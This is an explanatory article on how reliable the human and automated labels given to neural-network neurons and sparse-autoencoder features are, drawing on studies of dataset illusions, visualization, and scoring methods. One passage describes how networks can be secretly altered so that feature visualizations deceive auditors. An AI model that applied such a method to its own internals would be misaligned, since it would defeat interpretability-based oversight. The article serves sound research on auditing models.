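# How Reliable Are the Labels Given to Neurons, Features and Clusters in Neural Networks?

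## What a label on a model component claims

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in the field often pick one part of a network, look at the inputs that activate it most, and give it a short label such as "plural nouns" or "deception". They then use the labels to explain particular outputs, watch for unwanted behaviour, and decide which parts of a model to change. A label is usually based on a handful of examples, so it may fit few inputs beyond them.

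### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. Each position in this new list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token.

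Researchers first tried to name individual neurons, and sometimes succeeded. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to dog heads in any pose.

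Some other neurons don't fit a single label. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked at images generated to excite it as strongly as possible and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property common to all three. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

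The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network tracks more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, so every neuron takes part in several. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can take on several meanings without superposition. In a simple example, a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

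If a property lies across many neurons, the natural thing to name is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. Like a neuron, a direction yields one number per input. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and something has to select the ones worth naming. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active items out of a large dictionary. Each item is a feature. For a list of activations **x**, the SAE finds an approximation

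**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(**x**) is how active that feature is (zero or more), and **b** is a constant offset. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises the total of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues did this for a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096.

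Nothing in this training refers to human concepts or to what the model later does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they found close counterparts of some features in a second model trained from a different random start. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that an SAE's features are not the only possible decomposition of a model's activity, and they recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis in its own right. Here, "component" means a neuron, direction or feature, with no assumption about which is the right unit, and "cluster" means a group of components.

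### Found first, named afterwards

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to match a component with a concept. A researcher can start from a human concept and search the network for it, or split the network into components first and then work out what each one does, which the paper calls reverse engineering. The argument for reverse engineering is that a network may solve problems with concepts that people do not have, which a list drawn up in advance would miss. The drawback is that the components are unnamed at first, so the researcher has to find a label for each one.

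To label a component, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of texts or images, records how active the component is on each, and reads the inputs that activate it most. These are called the component's top-activating examples. A person, or now often another language model, then writes a phrase that fits them.

Suppose a feature's activation peaks on words like "dogs", "chairs" and "windows" in all of its top twenty passages. The labels "plural nouns", "nouns ending in s" and "ordinary physical things" all fit, and rereading the passages can't distinguish between them. Other words could, because "children" is plural without a final s, "theories" is plural but not a physical thing, and "bus" ends in s but is singular. The procedure as described doesn't test the feature on such words.

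### Four claims in one label

Someone who relies on a label such as "Arabic script" may be relying on any of four claims, each of which can be false while the others are true.

- **Sensitivity:** the component is active when the concept is present. Inputs that contain the concept and leave the component inactive refute this.
- **Specificity:** the component is active only when the concept is present. Inputs without the concept that activate the component refute this.
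- **Use:** the model uses the component to deal with that concept. The claim fails if changing the component's activation leaves the model's handling of the concept as it was, or changes something unrelated instead.
- **Uniqueness:** no other component fits the label as well. A single rival that matches the concept equally closely is enough to refute this.

In practice, people expect these claims to hold only most of the time. Bricken and colleagues tested versions of all four claims on a feature they labelled "Arabic script", and the results differed from claim to claim.

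Specificity held up well for strong activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share depends heavily on how active the feature is, rising from 25% where it barely registers to 98% at activations above 5. Sensitivity was weaker. In a random sample the feature stayed silent on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. At exactly those places another feature specific to Arabic script was active, and the dictionary contained at least two more that respond to Arabic and related scripts. So uniqueness fails here: several components deserve the label, and the one that carries it covers only part of the territory. (A feature for DNA sequences in the same dictionary had no such rivals.)

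To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers set it to zero and ran the rest of the model. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE was trained without the model's outputs and could not have been fitted to them.

They also say that they picked these features for being easy to test. Arabic has its own characters, so a program can identify Arabic tokens without using the feature. Most labels of interest have no such simple, independent test. There is none for "text about fantasy games", one of their own examples, let alone for "deception".

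Readers probably take the claim about use for granted more often than any other. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives a small example, a feature whose interpretation suggested that strengthening it would make a model mention pigeons more. The unmodified model completed "An example for a bird is" with a hummingbird. When the feature was strengthened, at three different settings, the model correctly described American robins. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions about a model's own identity. The label matched the kind of training text in which the feature was active, but not the effect of strengthening it.

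The effect of disturbing a component may overstate or understate what the component does. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (disturbing the component changes the output) from causal role (what the component computes). They borrow an example from songbirds. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, because the silencing also upsets regions downstream. After a permanent lesion to the same region, the song recovers. In a neural network, later parts can also make up for some of what a disturbed part no longer supplies, which makes the effect smaller.

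### From activation back to concept

People mostly use labels in reverse. When a feature labelled "deception" becomes active, they conclude that the text, or the model, is being deceptive. Brain imaging researchers faced the same problem earlier, and Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called the practice reverse inference. Experiments establish that a certain brain region becomes active when people engage in some mental process. Researchers in a later study then see the region active and infer the process. As deductive logic, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

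Activation can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activation in Broca's area, a region traditionally associated with language. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%), so activation is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. Someone who is 50% confident that a task involves language should become modestly more confident, at 69%, after seeing the region active.

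Model components can be far more selective than that and still mislead, because the concepts people care about are often rare. The following numbers are invented. A component fires on 90% of texts about X and on 1% of all other texts, and X is the subject of one text in a thousand. In a million texts:

| | Texts | Component fires |
|---|---|---|
| About X | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not about X | 999,000 | 9,990 |
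| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Of the 10,890 texts on which the component fires, 900 are about X, or roughly 8%. Although the component is 90 times as likely to fire on a text about X as on any other text, a much better ratio than for Broca's area, a reader who takes its firing to mean X will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. For that inference to be right half the time, the component would have to fire on only about 0.09% of other texts, instead of 1%.

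If the component fired hardest on X, every top-activating example could be about X even though more than nine in ten of all its firings were not. The Arabic feature looks impressive by comparison. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of tokens but accounts for 81% of the feature's activity, so the feature must be about 3,000 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other.

### The charge of telling just-so stories

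Biologists use "just-so story" as an insult for an evolutionary explanation whose only merit is that it sounds right. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, which tell children how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. The classic attack on such explanations is *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). Gould and Lewontin accused much of evolutionary biology of routinely breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing for each one a story about what natural selection made it for. If a trait looked less than ideal, the biologist explained it as a compromise between competing demands, so even imperfection counted as adaptation. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. Mosaics fit the ones in St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect made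 the spaces for them.

Labelling a network can follow the same routine. The researcher divides the model into components, finds a story for each, and can explain away an example that doesn't fit as a subtler case of the concept. Some components may be spandrels, by-products of training or of the SAE with no function of their own. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the phrase "just-so stories" for explanations that give only an illusion of understanding a model.

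*Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) replies to Gould and Lewontin that the alleged defects are essential features of research under any theory which, like natural selection, assumes that something is being maximised. On that view, a biologist is entitled to presume a function and look for it. Presuming that a component means something can likewise be defended as a way of generating guesses, but the guesses still need to be tested. Interpretability researchers have much less excuse than evolutionary biologists for leaving them untested, because evolutionary history cannot be rerun. A network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, allows exact measurement, perfect repetition and intervention at any point.

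Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures, and that its hypotheses should be specific enough to be proved wrong. They examined two cases: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, and the study of single neurons. The hypothesis "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" is untestable because nobody knows what "foundation" would rule out. "We should find selective neurons" can be tested, but finding some shows very little unless one knows how many would turn up by chance. Their strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also give a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations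 of neurons, in which case removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Earlier tests of this sort had produced conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known "sentiment neuron", found in 2017 in a network that predicts text. When other researchers later removed it, the network's ability to label sentiment barely changed. A different group found that removing neurons selective for linguistic properties did more harm than removing less selective ones. Neither result is conclusive, because removing one neuron reveals little about its role when others carry the same information.

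A label can pass a test and still be a poor explanation if its author has kept adjusting it to pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation. They require an explanation to be falsifiable and to trace a causal mechanism. Among explanations that meet both requirements, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data not used to make the explanation) and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary when no small edit improves its fit to the data by more than the edit adds in complexity. The label "plural nouns" starts out well by this standard, but it does worse once it becomes "plural nouns, plus some abbreviations, except in headings". If researchers add a clause for every counterexample, no evidence can refute the label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate SAE explanations as falsifiable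 but only moderately hard to vary, partly because some features have little effect on the model's output and partly because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show how much work it takes to support a label well. Olah and colleagues began with top-activating images, then generated images to excite the neurons and got curves. They drew artificial curves, straight lines and corners, and the neurons responded only to curves near the expected angle. When they rotated an image, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next angle started. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the weights leading into the neurons and checked that later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still allowed that the neurons might occasionally fire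 for something else.

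## How the choice of examples shapes the label

Few labels are checked as thoroughly as those of the curve detectors were. Most are based on ten or twenty top-activating examples, which depend on the texts or images the researcher searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that changing the dataset can completely change a neuron's apparent meaning.

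### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran sentences from several collections of text through the same model and looked at which ones most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" looked like a good label. Among passages from Wikipedia, however, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

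To see whether this was typical, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four text collections (the Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels). For each sentence, they recorded 768 activations at a marker that BERT places at the start of its input. These activations are commonly used to summarize a whole sentence. They then collected the ten sentences that most activated each of several randomly chosen neurons, and did the same for random directions, which are combinations of the 768 neurons with arbitrary weights. For comparison, they drew sets of ten sentences at random.

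Two annotators read each set and looked for a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
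| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The random sentences show that the annotators weren't simply finding patterns everywhere. The random directions are the most important part of the study, because nobody has any reason to think that BERT uses a combination with arbitrary weights for anything. Yet their top sentences looked as coherent as those of the neurons, with patterns that covered 6.9 sentences out of ten on average, against 6.8 for neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own, since an arbitrary direction would probably have produced one too. The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference between neurons and random directions, but a modest difference would not justify much confidence in a label. (Researchers have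 since compared SAE features with random baselines as well.)

### Why almost any direction seems to mean something

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that text collections differ a great deal. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the top sentences in each collection come from different regions of activation space.

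Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. Imagine a map where each sentence is a town and similar sentences are close together, though the real map has 768 dimensions. A neuron or direction is like "north", and its top-activating examples are the northernmost towns. Because neighbouring towns are alike, these may all be fishing villages in one country and mining towns in another. Someone who visits only the northernmost towns will find a pattern in both countries, but "north" means neither fishing nor mining.

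A concept can appear on such a map in three ways:

- A **global concept** becomes more common in some direction wherever one starts, just as June days get longer the farther north one goes.
- A **dataset-level concept** does this only in the region that one dataset occupies, as if towns got richer towards the north in one country and not in others.
- A **local concept** is a cluster with no direction, like a wine-growing valley. Sentences about it lie close together, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

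A label on a neuron implies that the neuron represents a concept globally, or at least across a whole dataset, but the ten examples that activate it most can look just as convincing when the concept holds only locally.

Sentences that score similarly along one direction may still be far apart in the full space, so the researchers checked whether a direction's top sentences are neighbours. They compared the distances among those sentences with the distances from each one to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for those without one (0.010). Both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show how much of the illusion it accounts for.

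The third cause is the annotators. One of them recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions and another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

Some unusual sentences also rank in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences, and even when they removed the most atypical 10%.

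BERT does have some global concepts. To find them, the researchers sorted the sentences in each collection by activation, divided them into five equal groups from weakest to strongest, and counted how often common words occurred in each group. For a given neuron and word, a steady rise or fall across all five groups would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, it occurred for 23% to 30% of the pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than the one in 13 million or so expected by chance if the collections were independent, but most trends that appear in one collection don't hold in all four. The words that most often had steady trends in all four were ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and "are". Someone reading ten questions about songs may not notice a pattern in words this common, even if the neuron responds to them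 across all kinds of text.

### Sampling beyond the strongest activations

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating any such analysis on several datasets. Merging the datasets and reading a single top ten wouldn't be enough, because the top-ten activations from two datasets fell in overlapping ranges in only 38% of their comparisons. In the other cases, every sentence in the merged top ten would come from one dataset.

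Top-activating examples also leave out most of what a component does. For instance, the Arabic feature is much less specific when it is weakly active, and someone who read only its top examples would not notice this.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) divides most bad labels into those that are too generic, like "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, and those that are too specific, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. Top-activating examples can lead to both mistakes. If a polysemantic neuron responds most strongly to one of its concepts, the top examples may show only that concept, and the label will be too specific. If the top examples all show birds in flight, an annotator may write "birds", which is too generic for a neuron that ignores birds on the ground.

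A common way to check a label is to show people the top examples again and ask whether the label fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this check leaves out weaker activations and inputs that match the label without activating the neuron. The paper proposes measuring the correlation between label and activation across all inputs instead.

To correct this when writing the label, a researcher can record a component's activation over a whole dataset, divide the range into bands, and draw the same number of examples from each band. Adding some inputs that leave the component inactive helps to show where the concept stops. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which top examples gave concise labels that missed much of a feature's activity, while sampling by bands could make labels too broad. If the weak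 activations have little in common, a single phrase that covers them all has to be vague. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating how well a label fits at each activation strength, as Bricken and colleagues did for an Arabic feature.

Many labels in use are still based on a feature's strongest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its own labels with two existing sets. One is from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, and appears to rely on top-activating examples. The other comes from MaxAct\*, which picks 15 examples at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. That gives more variety, but if a feature is active on hundreds of thousands of tokens, the top 1,000 are still a very small share of its activations.

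Van der Ben and colleagues also tested whether the choice of dataset matters for SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature, one language model wrote a label from up to ten top-activating passages, and another predicted the feature's activations from the label. The researchers repeated this with four text collections. Average scores stayed fairly similar, but the best-scoring features changed. When the score compared predicted with actual activation strengths, the ten best-scoring features overlapped less than ten picked at random would have, even between two collections of general web text.

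This supports the advice to use several datasets, but it doesn't show that SAE features change their apparent meaning as neuron 221 did. Much of the instability came from the test itself. For one feature, five draws of examples produced almost identical labels, but their scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels did vary somewhat with the dataset. Those written from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.94 for paraphrases of the same label.

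SAE features may also be less prone to the illusion. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so it has ten top-ranked sentences even in an irrelevant collection, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most inputs and may not be active anywhere in a collection. Of the 258 Pythia features active at least once in the first collection, only 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample.

### Images made to excite a unit

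Vision researchers can also generate an image instead of choosing photographs from a dataset. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit, which in this research is usually a neuron or a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. The resulting image, called a feature visualization, is not affected by coincidences in any one dataset, but it is an even more extreme input than a top-activating photograph.

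Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that feature visualizations mislead the viewer. They took one unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. The classifier controls a new unit, which copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is synthetic. A visualization of the new unit therefore shows a donut, although in photographs the unit responds to feathers and not to donuts. The researchers could do this for every unit in the last layer, and could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they shuffled the visualizations of the whole layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

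Their other method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite units far more than any photograph, so the researchers added units that output zero unless activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In a second network, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

These tricks require someone to alter the network on purpose, which matters mainly if an outside auditor relies on visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as "cat", and they asked whether a visualization of the cat unit activates the earlier layers as cat photographs do. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds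 of the network and rose only in the last third. A visualization of the cat unit therefore excites it by a largely different route through the network than a cat photograph does. The test doesn't cover visualizations of units in the middle of the network, such as the curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues had much other evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and exactly which inputs produce them can't guarantee better predictions on other inputs than always guessing the halfway value. Another unit could have the same extremes and behave differently in between. The same reasoning applies to top-activating photographs, which also show a unit only near its maximum. But this is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. The researchers recommend using feature visualizations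 to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### How well people predict a unit's behaviour

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn about a unit from extreme examples. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing.

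Predicting the effect of a change to an image was much harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would keep the unit more active. People chose correctly 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with other kinds. The simple rule of choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer patch was correct 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

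The test photographs in the first of these experiments came from the extremes of each unit's range, as the reference images did. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how much this mattered in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. In a version of the same task with 767 units from nine vision models, people scored about 80% with photographs as references, and units in newer or larger models were no easier to predict. For two of the models, the researchers then kept the reference images but took the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than almost all others do, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. Accuracy fell further with photographs from lower in the range. Units that people predicted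 well at the extremes were not reliably predictable with less extreme photographs.

This is the most direct evidence that what people learn from a unit's top examples applies mainly to its strongest activations. It concerns single units, though, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that combinations of neurons captured coherent concepts better on average than single neurons did.

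Later work suggests that even the original scores were too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the choice between two photographs but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the range, which show almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. They could reject the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references, without knowing what the unit responds to. This advantage differs in size between the models, and after adjusting for it, the model with the higher original score (83% against 80%) is the harder one to interpret.

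Colin and colleagues then designed tests that prevent this shortcut and applied them to SAE features from six image models. Participants saw the photographs that activated a feature most strongly, with the active regions marked, along with a synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Typical click scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six models, where 50 is chance, so participants had learned something about where the features respond. Their confidence didn't reliably indicate how much they had learned. They gave their highest confidence ratings to the features of a model called DINOv2, but their click scores were lowest for those features, and they agreed least about what the features were.

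## How labels are written and scored automatically

GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 307,200 neurons, and the SAE dictionaries of larger models can contain millions of features. Nobody can read examples for all of them, so researchers use language models to write and test the labels. The tests resemble the experiments in which people guessed which photograph would activate a unit. A scorer that has seen only the label predicts where the component is active, and the label scores well if the predictions are right.

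### Predicting a neuron from its label

The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's best model, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. **Collect examples.** Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and keep the neuron's 20 top-activating ones.
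2. **Write a label.** Show GPT-4 top passages with the activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. **Predict.** Give a scorer, also GPT-4, the label and some other passages without their activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. **Compare.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The last two steps make up the simulation score. If the actual activations at n tokens are a₁ to aₙ and the predicted ones are s₁ to sₙ, the score is the Pearson correlation

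r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(sᵢ − μₛ) / (σₐσₛ)

where μ is the mean of each list and σ its standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. In this invented example, a neuron responds to the name of a position in American football:

| | The | Patriots | tight | end | scored | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
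| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "football positions" | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "sport" | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0.11 |

The label "sport" fits the passage well, but it leads the scorer to predict activity on the wrong words. The score depends only on the pattern of predicted activity, so halving every prediction would not change it.

A neuron may barely activate in a handful of random passages, which leaves little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes passages that strongly activate the neuron with passages chosen at random. In a more demanding test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much its output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation,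 which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, in case GPT-4 was writing labels that only another model could use.

Most of the labels scored poorly. In one layer the average top-and-random score was 0.147, and scores were generally lower in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but described most of these neurons as not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

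The team got much higher scores by changing what they labelled. They started from random directions, wrote a label for each, adjusted the direction to match the label's predictions, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. Some of these directions may correspond to something the model uses, but we can't tell from the score, because the search selected directions that score well.

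A less drastic option is to keep the neuron and try many labels. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for all 458,752 neurons of one type in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron's top passages included a notice to shareholders in capital letters and texts in Russian and Italian. For this neuron, the label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A label about stability and reliability, a theme a reader might see in passages containing "stab", scored 0.08. Here the scoring worked as it should, giving low scores to plausible labels that didn't predict the neuron's activity.

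Choi and colleagues generated 25 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. These labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels written by people. Part of the lead may come from this selection.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the scorer has to rate every token. In a 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of a GPT-2 model would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own. The savings come from asking the scorer yes-or-no questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) defines two such tests and illustrates them with a feature labelled as responding to American football positions, specifically the tight end.

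**Detection** is the task of judging whether a whole passage activates the feature. The right answer is yes for "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss" and no for "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings".

In **fuzzing**, a scorer sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. The correct answer is yes when "tight end" is marked in the sentence about Gronkowski, but no when "about" is marked in a sentence on offensive line coaches, even though the topic is still football.

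A scorer can pass the detection test by recognising the general topic, but fuzzing also requires it to identify which words activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. A label about feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A rambling label about nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scored 0.68 and 0.56. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test.

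Labels that score well on one test don't always score well on another. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores. The name "fuzzing" also refers to more than one test. Paulo and colleagues mark the wrong words in passages that activate the feature, while Neuronpedia describes a version that marks random words in passages that don't.

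EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Random inactive passages rarely contain "stop", so testing on them seldom shows that the first label is too broad. Simulation has the same weakness. One remedy is to include passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 such passages per feature and has two language models test each other's labels.

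### An audit of the best-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked how well the highest-scoring GPT-2 XL labels described their neurons. They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each label. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and the researchers put each into a sentence to see whether the neuron became active. For the second, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the label. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers excluded the faulty and ambiguous ones.

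They then calculated three numbers:

- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron is active. It averaged 0.64.
- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label. It averaged 0.50.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It averaged 0.56.

Low precision is evidence that a neuron is less sensitive to a concept than its label claims, and low recall is evidence that it is less specific. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence with "Wednesday" but not to one with "Thursday". It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself".

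The labels did contain information, since the same labels paired with random neurons had an average F1 of 0.00. They were less useful for picking out particular neurons. Training a simple classifier on 16 neurons with labels similar to the one under test raised F1 to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69. Many neurons therefore carried information about the concept even though their labels didn't mention it.

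Among the 300 labels, F1 correlated at −0.1 with the original score, so a label at 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one at 0.8. The score may still be useful over its whole range, because all 300 labels came from the narrow band above 0.8, where even an informative score might not rank them well. The audit was also strict in counting any activation above zero, while simulation gives more weight to strong activations. But people who use a label to interpret a neuron's activity often ignore the difference between weak and strong activations too.

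Huang and colleagues show with an example how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. The original score used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages does, the probability of that is

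1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appeared in one passage out of a thousand, the test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time. The audit detects the mistake by basing its test inputs on the label, so about half of them contain "2001".

Some labels were too vague to test cleanly. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of all the GPT-2 XL labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. (They also changed the neurons' activations and found little evidence that the model used them as the labels implied.)

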